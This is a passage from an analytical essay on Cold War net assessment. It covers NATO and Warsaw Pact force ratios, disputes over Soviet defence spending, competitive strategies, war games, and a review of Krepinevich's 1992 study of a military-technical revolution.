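### What a few days of warning were worth

The forces in the region were only those available on the first day of a crisis. The Pact could bring in another 40 to 80 divisions from the western Soviet Union, and NATO another 6 to 20, mostly from the United States and France. Some could arrive within days and others would take weeks, so the ratio depended on when each side began to mobilise.

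Analysts described the timing with a pair of numbers. In a "10/5" scenario the Pact prepares for ten days before attacking and NATO for five, because NATO takes five days to notice and react. Thomson drew the following lessons from years of computer simulations:

- If the Pact had five days and NATO only one, NATO would probably lose decisively, perhaps within a week. With two more days NATO would have a good chance of stopping the first assault.
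- If the Pact had ten days and NATO five, NATO might lose 100 to 200 km of territory in the north within a few weeks.
- If NATO had about three weeks, the war could become a slow struggle of attrition, which was the best of these outcomes for NATO.

So two days of political hesitation could decide whether NATO held, although they would not change the number of tanks on either side.

Analysts also had to decide when Soviet reservists would be ready to fight. Many Soviet divisions had only part of their manpower in peacetime and would need to call up men who had not trained recently. Some analysts ignored the problem and counted these divisions at full strength within days. Others left them out until they had finished training, which would take about 30 days for the better-manned divisions and 60 or even 130 for the rest. Thomson preferred to assume they would go forward early but count them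 at reduced strength, since he thought a commander in a major war would not hold troops back for small gains in training. NATO lost badly in most of the simulations that counted the divisions at full strength within days, but it held when low-readiness divisions stayed at home until fully trained.

### How much superiority is enough

Even an agreed ratio would not show who would win. Many analysts thought NATO was fairly safe if the attacker's advantage across the whole front was below 1.5:1. They based this threshold on a military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Without an overall advantage of at least 1.5:1, an attacker supposedly could not concentrate enough troops to reach 3:1 anywhere.

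The political scientist Stephen Biddle showed that this was wrong. An attacker could achieve 3:1 in one of nine sectors with an overall advantage of only 1.25:1. If the defender has one unit in each sector, the attacker has 11.25 units. It can put 3 of them in one sector and still have 8.25 for the other eight, slightly more than the defender has there.

Thomson called the origins of these thresholds "murky and dubious". Some analysts raised the figure to 2:1 to allow for NATO's better air forces. Thomson described this as "adding an arbitrary number to a dubious number".

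He proposed a different measure. A defender has to cover the whole front whatever the attacker does, and only the forces left over can reinforce a threatened sector or counterattack. Let P be the Pact's strength, N NATO's strength, and M the minimum needed to cover the front, all in equivalent divisions. Thomson's measure of the imbalance is then:

(P − M) / (N − M)

He assumed one division for every 30 km, so each side needed about 22 to cover a 650 km front. At the start of the 10/5 scenario, the Pact would have about 42 equivalent divisions ready and NATO 25 to 30. The ratio of total divisions would be between 1.4:1 and 1.7:1, which many analysts would have found tolerable. But after covering the front, the Pact would have 20 divisions left and NATO only 3 to 8, a ratio between 2.5:1 and almost 7:1.

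This measure comes closer to explaining how NATO would lose. In Thomson's simulations, catastrophe came when the NATO commander ran out of reserves, thinned the front line to replace them, and allowed a breakthrough. If the Pact had 60 divisions to spare and NATO had 15, adding five NATO divisions would improve the ratio as much as removing 15 from the Pact. Thomson therefore thought that NATO could gain more by adding forces than by negotiating cuts.

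The measure is also very sensitive to how much front each division is assumed to hold. Thomson wrote that estimates usually ran from 25 to 30 km per division. At 25 km, NATO would need 26 divisions to cover the line, and would have anywhere from four to spare to one too few. If it were one short, the ratio would have no useful meaning. Analysts can therefore use the measure to identify the problem, but not to estimate its size reliably.

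### The dispute of 1988

In the 1980s many academics thought NATO was in better shape than governments believed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly in Central Europe. He thought they lacked the overwhelming numbers to wear NATO down and would need a rapid armoured breakthrough, for which the terrain offered few good routes. Barry Posen, another political scientist, concluded in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?* (1988) that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal if one credited NATO for its greater efforts in command and logistics and made reasonable assumptions about mobilisation.

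NATO had more people supporting each combat unit than the Pact did, and Posen reasoned that this must be worth something in battle. According to Thomson, Posen credited NATO for command and logistics by raising the strength of its units by 50 percent. Applied to the quality-weighted totals in the table, this credit raises NATO's 27 divisions to about 40, the same as the Pact's.

Thomson accepted that Posen had raised an important point but thought the difference could have other explanations. The Pact might have planned to draw its support troops and trucks from the civilian economy in wartime. Or its way of fighting might have needed less support, since an attacker chooses where to concentrate while a defender has to supply the whole front. He preferred to represent supplies and repairs directly in a simulation. Thomson also complained that Posen had combined several favourable assumptions,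 including slow Soviet reinforcement and a simultaneous start to mobilisation. He thought almost any model would have shown NATO doing well under those assumptions.

Eliot Cohen attacked both Mearsheimer and Posen that summer in *Toward Better Net Assessment*, an article in *International Security*. Skypek cites it as a critique of assessments that rely too much on the size and position of forces. He also cites Cohen in support of the view that an analysis is incomplete if it separates military decisions from political ones. This objection is serious in Central Europe because the outcome in Thomson's scenarios depended on a political question, whether NATO's governments would agree to mobilise on the second day of a crisis or the sixth.

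Mearsheimer and Posen replied in the same journal in spring 1989, in an exchange with Cohen called *Reassessing Net Assessment*. Their earlier work already contained part of a defence. Mearsheimer's 1982 argument had been largely about strategy and terrain, and Posen had adjusted the numbers because a plain count of weapons left out command and support. Posen had also stated his assumptions openly enough for Thomson to find the 50 percent figure and object to it, which a critic cannot do with an overall impression, however well informed.

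Meanwhile, Mearsheimer was having a separate argument with Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, about the 3:1 rule. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes how Epstein used the historian Trevor Dupuy's data on past battles against Mearsheimer, who then questioned the data. Dupuy defended the data in his own article, and the editors then ended the exchange. The rule was hard to test against history because the experts could not agree on what the record showed.

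Cohen seems to have been right that the academics' models could not settle the question, but judgment without a model might not have done better. Thomson, whose conclusions were much gloomier than Posen's, also found that the inputs mattered more than the model, and his own inputs included 31 East European divisions. A year after he wrote, the communist governments of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia fell with little resistance. Their armies might still have fought in 1988, but the collapse suggests that whether they would fight deserved more weight than any refinement of the tank scores.

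A later article in Military Strategy Magazine makes the harder-to-answer criticism that most of these analyses, including Mearsheimer's, did not assess NATO's overall capability using its actual policy, doctrine, force structures and plans. Outsiders could not have seen most of the plans, which is one argument for having an office inside the government do this work.

### How much the Soviet Union spent on defence

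The other great measurement dispute of the Cold War was about money. The share of a country's output that goes to defence, usually called the defence burden, is a simple fraction:

burden = D / Y

D is defence spending and Y is gross national product (GNP), the total value of what the economy produces, both in the same year's prices. A high burden means the country gives up a lot of consumption and investment for its forces and may struggle to sustain that spending. The size of the Soviet burden therefore mattered to anyone who hoped to wear the Soviet Union down by making the competition more expensive.

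Neither term was available. The Soviet government published a single figure for defence, around 17 billion roubles a year in the mid-1970s, which Western analysts did not believe. The CIA therefore made its own estimate. Its analysts counted what the Soviet military had, such as soldiers, ships and tanks. For many of the weapons, they estimated the cost of producing them in the United States, then converted the dollars into roubles.

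The conversion from dollars to roubles was a weak point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand tanks would cost $500 million to build in America. If Soviet factories need half a rouble to do what American factories do for a dollar, the tanks cost 250 million roubles. If they need a whole rouble, the same tanks cost 500 million roubles, so the spending figure doubles with no change in the army.

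In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defense burden from 6–8 percent of GNP to 11–13 percent. Most of the change came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, and very little from finding more weapons. The agency concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought. The revision was therefore evidence of economic weakness, though a newspaper reader who learned that the estimate had nearly doubled could easily have imagined a huge arms build-up.

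Dollar figures were misleading in another way. The CIA also estimated what the Soviet forces would cost at American prices, to compare the two countries' efforts directly. These estimates valued poorly paid Soviet conscripts at American military wages, so when the United States ended conscription in 1973 and had to pay more to attract volunteers, the dollar value of the Soviet army rose as well.

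The denominator was just as uncertain. Soviet statistics left out many services and used prices set by planners, so the CIA had to reconstruct GNP. Igor Birman, an émigré Soviet economist, argued that the CIA's estimate was far too high because it overvalued shoddy or unwanted goods. Marshall also believed that the CIA was overestimating the size of the Soviet economy.

He had suspected since before the 1976 revision that the burden estimate was too low. By the late 1980s the CIA's figure was 15 to 17 percent, and Marshall thought the true one was probably between 20 and 30 percent. Besides doubting the CIA's GNP figure, he wanted to include costs that it left out:

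- preparations for war in the civilian economy, such as spare factory capacity, stockpiles, civil defence, and ships or aircraft built to military requirements
- the cost of the Soviet empire, such as subsidies to Eastern Europe and aid to Cuba and Vietnam

Suppose defence costs 15 and GNP is 100, so the burden is 15 percent. Adding 5 for the extra costs raises it to 20 percent. If GNP is really only 80, the burden is 25 percent. If GNP is 67, the burden is about 30 percent, double the original estimate, even though the count of weapons hasn't changed.

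Marshall's broader definition is defensible for measuring how much the rivalry strained the Soviet economy, since subsidies to Cuba were a cost of competing with the United States. But a comparison must then also count American foreign aid and any American civilian spending that served military purposes. Otherwise it would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

The size of the Soviet defence burden remained uncertain even after the Soviet Union ended. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a new official defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the old one and equal to roughly 8 percent of GNP. He later wrote in his memoirs that military production had taken about 20 percent of GNP, and that even most of the leadership had not known the true figures. The two claims may be partly compatible, because the state set low prices for the materials and equipment that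 went into weapons, so even an accurate total of the defence ministry's payments would have left out much of what the weapons cost the country.

So Marshall was probably right that the early CIA figures understated the burden, and the figure Gorbachev recalled is at the bottom of Marshall's range. No archival evidence has confirmed 30 percent, and there may be no precise answer, since there were no market prices from which to calculate one.

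The agency's method still had advantages over guessing. According to a CIA article defending this kind of work, the agency's economists used similar techniques in 1962 to estimate Soviet gold reserves. Their estimate was far below the level experts had accepted on intuition, and it showed that Soviet leaders faced a harder choice between military and civilian spending than outsiders had assumed.

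### Easy counts and false precision

Analysts prefer to count things they can see. In his 1988 thesis on net assessment, US Navy lieutenant Anthony Konecny describes how the Navy used to demonstrate the growth of the Soviet fleet by counting the days its ships spent away from home waters. This was easy to count, but it didn't measure what the fleet could do in a war. Nobody had much reason to say so while the number was rising and supporting the Navy's budget requests. After 1984 the number began to fall, which implied that the threat was shrinking, just as the Soviets were introducing large, modern ships and preparing to launch an aircraft carrier. The Soviet government might have cut spending on naval operations to help the economy, or the navy might have been building fewer but bigger ships, or keeping its forces in port until it needed them.

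Asking in advance what else could change the number is a useful precaution. If the Navy had in 1980 listed budget cuts and a change in operating habits as possible causes, the rise would have been harder to present as proof of a growing threat, and the later fall would have been less embarrassing.

False precision can spoil even a well-chosen measure. A tank ratio of 2.14:1 looks accurate to within one percent, although analysts could not predict to within a week when many of the crews would be ready. Thomson prints the ratio of equivalent divisions as 1.5:1 in one place and 1.6:1 in another. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the ratio depended far more on whether the East Europeans fought. Even if the figures are rounded, the reader still needs to know which assumption, if wrong, would reverse the conclusion.

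Some conclusions hold whichever of the disputed assumptions are right. The United States spent about 6 percent of its GNP on defence in the mid-1980s. Every estimate of the Soviet burden for that decade is higher, from the official 8 percent to Marshall's 30 percent. An assessor could therefore have told the Secretary of Defense with some confidence that the competition was taking a larger share of the Soviet economy than of the American one, but not whether that share was a third larger or five times as large.

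## Finding asymmetries and testing them with trends, scenarios and war games

The heavier Soviet defence burden was an asymmetry, a lasting difference between rivals that gives one of them an advantage. Any two countries differ in thousands of ways, and most of these differences don't affect their competition. An assessor has to find the few that do, then check whether they will last and whether they would help in a war or a crisis.

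Bracken uses the American car industry to show how easy it is to study the wrong competitors. In the 1970s General Motors (GM) studied Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology, hired from the same labour markets and bought the same kind of steel. Toyota and Nissan, which organised production and inventories in a fundamentally different way, were more dangerous competitors. GM and Ford lost market share to Japanese companies for the next thirty years. GM knew a great deal about companies that worked the way it did, so it had little reason to question its own methods.

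### Skypek's four parts

Skypek, drawing on Eliot Cohen, divides a net assessment into trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He explains them with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange.

Green buys new combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys the munitions, while Orange still has none. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Green starts with 100 aircraft, each flies one mission a day, and one mission in twenty destroys its target. Green can destroy 5 targets a day. After a decade of purchases, it has 200 aircraft and can destroy 10 targets a day. If precision munitions then raise the success rate to one in two, it can destroy 100. An analyst who tracked only the number of aircraft would report a steady, modest build-up and miss the tenfold increase in the number of targets Green can destroy each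 day.

The analyst also reads Green's doctrine to learn how Green plans to use the aircraft. If the air force has been moving from defending its own airspace towards attacking other countries, Orange has much more reason to worry about the munitions. Doctrine can also be a clue to what a state fears and which interests it would fight for.

The comparison shows that Green is now far stronger in the air, but Orange still has the better army and navy. Each will prepare for war with these asymmetries in mind.

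The analyst then tests the asymmetries with scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. If Orange seizes a border town overnight, its troops may be in place among the civilians before Green's aircraft can do much. If Orange has to send an armoured force along a single desert road, Green could destroy most of it on the way. Green's air advantage is the same in both cases, but it would decide only the battle on the desert road.

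Skypek's outline of a finished assessment has two halves:

1. Political-military context: trends in the balance, doctrinal asymmetries, each side's perceptions, and scenarios.
2. Assessment of the balance: strategic asymmetries, opportunities in the wider environment, the effect of other states and alliances, and questions that need more work.

He lets the analyst choose the order of the four parts. But the scenarios are in the half that supplies context, so an analyst who follows the outline uses them to reach a judgment, not as the judgment itself. The outline has no entry for a forecast or a recommendation, although listing opportunities comes close to recommending them. Perceptions have their own entry because countries act on what they believe. For example, if Orange's leaders overrate Green's air force, they might give up a province they could have held.

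Outsiders have few real assessments to compare with this outline. In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, his review of a 2020 essay collection of the same name, Hoffman wanted more historical examples of how to structure an assessment, but suspected that they were too highly classified for the book.

### Why assessors study a rival's habits

To judge whether an asymmetry will last, an assessor needs some idea of how the rival will respond to it. Predicting the response as if the rival were one intelligent person is easy but can mislead. RAND analysts did this early in the Cold War when they tried to predict where the Soviet Union would base its bombers. They expected it to use airfields deep in the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, because newer bombers had enough range to operate from there, trains could bring supplies, and American bombers would have had trouble reaching the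 airfields. But the Soviet air force kept using exposed airfields near the border, which it had built for earlier, shorter-range aircraft.

The usual explanation is inertia. The air force already had runways near the border, and large organisations tend to keep using what they have. American practice offered a hint of this. In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and other RAND analysts found that the US Air Force planned to rely on overseas bases that Soviet bombers could easily destroy.

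A sensible planner might also have kept the old airfields, because new ones in Siberia would be expensive or because many of his targets were in Europe, so the episode does not prove that the Soviets were irrational. The RAND analysts needed a theory of irrational behaviour less than they needed to know what the Soviet air force already owned and which wars it was planning for.

Which service controlled a weapon also mattered. According to Balzer (2024), the Soviet Ground Forces at first ran the strategic missile arsenal and did not share the US Air Force's interest in striking another continent. An analyst who knew this would have expected much of the early Soviet effort to go into missiles for use against nearby countries. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) also describes how American planners agonised over a long-range threat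 while the Soviets concentrated at first on their own region.

An assessor asks which organisation controls the money, what it bought before, what its leaders fear, and whose careers depend on the next purchase. In a 1979 conference talk, *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, Robert Shishko of RAND said that researchers had produced a wealth of material on organisational processes, and that the field had divided into a school that borrowed from business planning and another that drew on economics.

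An analyst can explain almost any decision by habit after the fact, which is the problem of accommodation again. In the bomber case, though, an analyst who believed in inertia would have expected the aircraft to stay near the border even after their range increased, while the single-person model led RAND to expect the opposite. A new leader or a budget crisis can also force an organisation to abandon a forty-year-old habit within two years.

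### Competitive strategies and Soviet air defence

A country may be able to exploit a rival's predictable habits. This was the idea behind competitive strategies, a programme that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first Secretary of Defense, announced in February 1986. Andre reviewed the programme for the Pentagon in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (1990). The programme's planners were to set a lasting American strength against a lasting Soviet weakness and think through at least three steps: an American move, the likely Soviet response, and an American counter-response. Their planning period began five years ahead and ran for another fifteen to twenty years or more.

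The planners could try to gain an advantage by making the Soviets spend money on less threatening forces, keep forces that would be easy to defeat, or replace equipment that an American innovation had made obsolete. They could also try to make Soviet leaders doubt that an important part of their own forces would work.

Weinberger's reports to Congress cited the ability of American bombers to get through Soviet air defences as a past success. The argument is that the Soviet Union had about 60,000 km of land border and coastline to defend, and bombers could approach from many directions. A bomber could attack many kinds of targets in many countries, while an anti-aircraft missile could only shoot at aircraft within range. Each time the Americans improved their bombers, by teaching crews to fly low or by adding better jamming equipment, the Soviets had to improve defences across a huge area,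 with money they could not then spend on tanks or missiles aimed at NATO.

Soviet air defences could have saved cities by shooting down some American bombers, which carried a large share of the United States' nuclear explosive power. But many Americans thought the Soviet spending was futile because air defences could not stop intercontinental missiles. The United States had let its own air defences shrink partly for that reason.

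It is hard to say what each side paid. The Reagan administration budgeted $20.5 billion, in 1981 prices, for 100 B-1B bombers. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10,000 air-defence radars, more than 1,000 interceptor aircraft and thousands of missile launchers. These would have cost far more than 100 bombers, but the Soviets had built them up over decades, against several generations of American aircraft. Andre quotes Marshall as admitting that in every earlier case he knew of, "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". Officials had perhaps made rough estimates of what each side would spend, but without considering when.

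Comparing total spending can be badly misleading, because it ignores what each side would have spent anyway and the size of its economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that Blue spends $20 billion on bombers and Red spends $60 billion on air defence over the same years. Blue seems to have made Red spend three dollars for each dollar of its own. But if Red would have spent $45 billion without the bombers, they caused only $15 billion of the spending, which is less than Blue paid. Now suppose that Blue would have paid $12 billion for the bombers just for their use in war. Blue then spent only an extra $8 billion to put pressure on Red, and got almost two dollars of Red spending for each of those dollars. If Red's economy is half the size of Blue's, the $15 billion is also as large a share of it as $30 billion would be of Blue's.

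Listing the bombers in the late 1980s as a successful strategy involved a good deal of hindsight. The United States had built them mainly to attack the Soviet Union, and had been doing so for decades before Weinberger announced competitive strategies. Marshall did say that a number of earlier officials had thought about shaping Soviet spending, so some of them probably had the bombers' effect on that spending in mind.

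Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had given a reason to doubt that the effect was large. According to Balzer, they thought the German invasion had already inclined the Soviets to spend heavily on defending their territory. The Soviet Union also had a separate air-defence service, preeminent in its military, which would have asked for money whatever the Americans built.

One of the programme's guidelines was that the best strategy exploits an opponent's lasting predispositions, because his response is then easier to predict. But the stronger the predisposition, the more he would have spent on that response anyway, and the less credit the strategy deserves for the spending. The American bombers may have had more effect on which radars and missiles the Soviets bought than on how much they spent.

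A better test would compare Soviet air-defence spending before and after American decisions about bombers. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and Reagan revived it in 1981, so the spending might have slowed in between. The test would still be imperfect, because Carter chose to arm older bombers with cruise missiles, which the Soviets also had to defend against.

Money spent on interceptors cannot be spent on weapons for invading West Germany, which was one attraction of the idea. But an air-defence force that expects intruders can also make terrible mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet interceptor shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. A policy of imposing costs can't be blamed for that. But any policy that works by making a nuclear-armed rival more afraid of attack could make an accidental war more likely, and comparing the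 two sides' spending does not measure that risk.

Senior officials met in a Competitive Strategies Council, and task forces of officers proposed strategies for a war in Europe and for long-range non-nuclear weapons, but some in the services resisted. When Weinberger's staff asked for examples of programmes that supported competitive strategies, a senior official in one military department replied that its entire current budget plan was "a competitive strategy". The initiative had essentially stopped by January 1989.

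Marshall had helped to design the organisation of the competitive strategies programme, and the director of net assessment sat on its steering group. The programme was separate from his office's assessments, so he did not break his own rule against making recommendations. But its purpose was to make recommendations, and he was less detached from them than the rule alone would suggest.

### Extending a trend

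Planning twenty years ahead requires some idea of what the balance will be then, and the simplest way to get one is to extend a trend. Bracken gives an example that took little mathematics. In 1940 a small group in London analysed British fighter losses in the Battle of France, in what its leader called "an impromptu two-hour study". Bracken says the study led the government to evacuate its army instead of reinforcing it.

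Invented figures show how such a calculation works. If a country has F fighters, loses L a day and replaces R a day, it will run out after this many days:

F / (L − R)

With 600 fighters, 25 losses a day and 10 replacements a day, the force would last 40 days. If sending more squadrons to France raised losses to 35 a day, it would last 24. Even if the air force would stop fighting before it lost its last aircraft, the calculation is useful because it shows that the current policy cannot continue for long and that sending more squadrons would shorten the time left.

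An analyst has much less reason to expect a trend to continue at a constant rate over decades. The first step is still to extend the trend to see where it would lead. The analyst then asks what is driving it, what could speed it up or stop it, and which of those changes the measure would not show, just as the count of aircraft did not show Green's new munitions. For Skypek, the purpose of studying long-term trends is to help officials understand such possible shocks.

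Bracken prefers simple models for this work because complex ones often hide their assumptions. He thinks modellers often choose assumptions that make the modelling easier and seldom discuss how uncertain the relationships are. His complaint is reasonable, but an analyst can hide assumptions in a simple trend too. For example, the forecast of 1,200 missiles facing Taiwan assumed a constant rate.

### What scenarios and war games can show

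In a war game, people play out a scenario. A Red team and a Blue team make decisions, and a neutral Control team decides what happens as a result. Red and Blue each have to respond to what the other has done, which an analyst writing alone can avoid.

A single game can show that something is possible, provided that Control's rulings were realistic. If Orange's team finds a way to close Green's airfields with a few hundred commandos, Green's planners can no longer assume the airfields are safe.

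Games also let planners see how people react. Blue may send ships to a strait to reassure its allies, and Red may take this as preparation for an attack. Skypek thinks games help to prevent mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world as the analyst does. Games only partly prevent it, because American officers usually play Red. The four tools Andre considers most promising for competitive strategies are assessments of military balances, games about long-term competition, studies of particular military contingencies, and Soviet-style analysis, in which American analysts work through a problem with Soviet methods. A Red team that has first learned how the Soviet General Staff calculated its chances is less likely to play as Americans would.

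Finally, players notice options that the planners overlooked. A losing team has a strong reason to look for an unusual move, while a planner at a desk may not.

None of this gives a probability. If Orange wins seven games out of ten, that does not mean it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war. The ten games may share the same players, rules and mistaken belief about Green's munitions. People also often choose the opening situation because it is interesting or worrying, not because it is likely. Playing another hundred games would give a more precise win rate for the game, but it would not correct an error in the rules.

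Those running the competitive strategies programme seem to have expected more than this from war games. A War Game Committee was to determine whether the strategies proposed by the first task force were valid. A game could expose a flaw in a strategy, such as an obvious Soviet reply that the task force had missed, but because no Soviet officers were playing, it could not show that the Soviets would respond as the strategy required.

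A game can also give the wrong answer because someone has skewed it to get the result they want. In a 1992 study for Marshall's office, Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on its staff, recommended simulations as a cheap way to test new kinds of military units, but warned that people had "rigged" them before. He added that honest tests can also mislead, because new weapons often have technical faults and the people using them have not learned to work together. A promising method may therefore do worse at first than the old one.

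### A worked assessment: the military-technical revolution

Krepinevich's study is probably the best-known product of the Office of Net Assessment. A Washington think tank that he directed published it ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution*, with a foreword in which Marshall warned that it was not typical. It made little use of secret information, speculated about the future, and relied on panels of experts, where the office usually relied on one person or a small group. It also had no single adversary, or "Red." Even so, it is a rare chance to see how the office worked.

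In the mid- to late 1970s, Marshall's staff noticed that Soviet officers were writing about a coming revolution in warfare. The officers had watched the Americans develop accurate long-range weapons and better sensors. They expected armies to link these in a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that could find targets deep in enemy territory and destroy them almost at once. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* quotes Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who in 1984 expected such weapons to make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive.

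Marshall wanted to know whether they were right. According to his foreword, his office had earlier concluded that, because the Soviets seemed so worried, it would be useful to worry them more by investing further in these weapons. The office was applying the logic of competitive strategies years before the programme had a name.

Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, defines such a revolution by four elements: new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of operating, and new organisations. Armies become dramatically more effective only when all four are combined. He aimed to judge whether a revolution was under way, how far it had gone, who might compete in it, and what problems it would raise for the Defense Department's leaders.

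Besides the Soviet writings, his main evidence was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq. He thought the coalition might have used the first reconnaissance-strike complex. But it had needed almost six months to connect its systems, and even then it achieved only a fraction of their potential. American forces had trouble finding mobile missiles and judging which targets they had destroyed. Tons of maps reached the region, but some commanders worked from rough grids on sketch paper.

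He concluded from this that the revolution had begun but was still at an early stage. The reasoning is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because he counted successes as signs of a revolution and failures as signs that it was still young. He also took the lack of writing on how to use the new systems as a sign that the revolution was young, though it could equally have meant that no revolution was coming.

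The panel experts seemed to agree that a period of major change had begun. But Marshall had chosen the panels partly to create a shared vocabulary for discussing such change, and people who learn to use the same terms may come to agree more than the evidence justifies.

**The historical comparisons.** Krepinevich compared the early 1990s with the early 1920s, when armies had tanks, aircraft and radios but did not yet know how best to use them. He drew several lessons from earlier cases:

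- In the American Civil War both sides were slow to adapt to rifles and railways, so neither gained a large advantage and both suffered terrible losses.
- By 1940 Germany alone had built a new way of fighting around its tanks, aircraft and radios, which gave it a decisive advantage over France.
- The United States and Japan both mastered aircraft carriers between the world wars, so neither dominated the sea as Germany had briefly dominated the land.
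- Nuclear weapons were so obviously powerful that other countries soon competed to get them.

Britain was his main example of a country that had good ideas and failed to use them. British writers were among the first to describe fast armoured warfare, but the army never reorganised to fight that way. British carriers also developed slowly because the air force controlled their aircraft. The US Navy, by contrast, judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch. Germany may have benefited from defeat, because the peace treaty had taken away its tanks and aircraft, so its officers could think about new ones without defending old ones.

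These cases support his claim that technology is not enough. They are weaker evidence that a revolution was coming, because one did come in every case. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions for an atomic battlefield, then abandoned the design within a few years. Including failures like this one would have better shown how often people expect a revolution that never comes. Krepinevich also saw a trend towards shorter intervals between revolutions, but he counted only about four in two centuries, so one more or one fewer could change the trend.

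Krepinevich found that the United States had a clear lead over every rival. He saw an asymmetry in its skill at combining many systems and networks, which he thought a rival would find harder to copy than any single weapon. He expected future wars to become contests between "hiders" and "finders", with each side trying to find the other's forces while hiding its own. If two advanced powers fought, both might have strong reasons to strike first.

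He also found an asymmetry that favoured weaker countries. The United States wanted to control space, the air and the sea, but a regional opponent might only need to stop the Americans from using them, which is much easier. He thought Germany and Japan already had the resources to compete, while China, India and Israel might begin to compete seriously in about ten years. He was unsure about France and Russia, so he put them in both groups.

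The biggest American weakness he saw was organisational. He found "little evidence" that the defence establishment was even considering large changes.

The study is presented as a diagnosis, but many of its important claims are about the future. Even the central finding, that a revolution is in its early stages, includes a forecast that the revolution will happen. The table paraphrases some of the study's statements.

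| Statement | Kind | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads and has no equal rival | Diagnosis | Evidence of an equal rival in 1992 |
| Sooner or later, leading powers will use the new technologies to become dramatically more effective | Forecast with no date | Nothing, by any particular year |
| The change will probably take 10 to 20 years, or longer | Forecast with a loose date | Completion well before 2002 |
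| Tanks, manned aircraft and large surface ships will probably become less central | Forecast of direction, with no date | Armed forces relying on them as much as ever after a long period |
| The regional opponent of ten years from now will almost certainly be more formidable than Iraq was in 1990 | Dated forecast | A weaker opponent in 2002 |
| Russia will lack the resources to compete for perhaps a decade at least | Forecast with a rough date | Serious Russian competition in the 1990s |
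| Revolutions could come closer together if capable states choose to compete | Conditional forecast | Vigorous competition without shorter intervals |
| It is probably most prudent to seek dominance only in certain key areas | Recommendation | A better use of the same resources |

Krepinevich gives no numerical probabilities, and phrases such as "or longer" make several of the forecasts almost impossible to disprove. A version of the hypothesis in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* gives the revolution "the next twenty to fifty years", so it would take even longer to disprove. The forecast about the next Iraq is much bolder because it includes a date and the words "almost certainly".

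The study also contains a scenario about a "Streetfighter State", a hostile regional power with nuclear weapons, missiles and access to commercial satellites. It starts with terrorism and subversion, which are too ambiguous to provoke an American attack. If war breaks out anyway, it sets off nuclear explosions in space to damage American electronics, surrounds its own important sites with hostages, and places its forces next to chemical plants. If American troops invade, it poisons water supplies, burns forests and fights on as a guerrilla force.

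Krepinevich called this "probably a worst-case scenario" and listed what it assumed. The leaders must be able to carry out an unusual strategy, the people must be wholly committed to the regime, and the regime must keep control of events in the chaos of war. He had also not allowed for American countermeasures. Adding details makes a scenario more vivid but also gives it more ways to fail. Suppose each of the three assumptions has a 70 percent chance of being true, and so does the assumption that no countermeasure works. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is about 24 percent (0.7⁴). They are probably not independent, since a committed population would make it easier to keep control, but the combined chance can't exceed 70 percent.

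The scenario can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Planners can learn from it that accurate weapons may be of little use against an enemy who hides behind hostages, and that American dependence on satellites is a weakness even a poor country could exploit. But Krepinevich introduced it with a forecast that such a state would arguably be the most formidable threat to the United States over the next 10 to 20 years, and the scenario's details are not evidence for it.

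The study ended with four questions for senior officials: how to identify the right innovations, how to get the armed services to adopt them, whether a purchasing system that demanded precise requirements in advance could cope with weapons whose use was still uncertain, and whether the United States should share its new capabilities with allies, lend them, or keep them to itself. Krepinevich discussed the options but mostly left the answers open, as the office's rule required. He said, however, that the changes would take decades and that officials had time to think because no rival was close.

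A more serious gap was in the indicators, the observable signs, named in advance, that would support or undermine the diagnosis. Krepinevich wrote that the United States should draw up a list of "warning indicators" to detect when another country was entering the competition, but he did not supply one. He came closest to giving an indicator for the revolution itself when he wrote that a key breakthrough would come once the United States had connected its networks for finding targets to its networks of weapons. An official could have checked the progress of this connection every few years, but Krepinevich did not say how complete it would have to be.

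## How well the Pentagon office's judgments have held up

Krepinevich finished his study of a coming revolution in warfare in 1992, long enough ago to compare some of its forecasts with events.

| Forecast of 1992 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The regional opponent of ten years from now will almost certainly be more formidable than Iraq was in 1990 | The United States fought the Taliban in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Both governments fell within about two months, and Iraq's army was much weaker than in 1990 | Wrong about the opponents America actually fought |
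| Russia will lack the resources to compete for perhaps a decade at least | Russia cut its forces deeply and defaulted on its debt in 1998 | Right |
| China, India and Israel might begin to compete seriously in about ten years | China did, on roughly that schedule | Right about China, but "might" commits the author to little |
| Tanks, manned aircraft and large surface ships will probably become less central | In Ukraine drones have destroyed many tanks, and missiles sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet, but the leading armed forces still buy all three | Partly right so far |

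Only the boldest of the four forecasts failed. The forecast about Russia held up, but it was easy to make a few months after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge an office by, and Marshall had warned that this study was not typical. But outsiders have little other evidence. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, wrote a hostile review of Krepinevich and Barry Watts's biography of Marshall for The National Interest in 2014. He counted roughly 25 net assessments since 1973, of which the government had declassified only this study.

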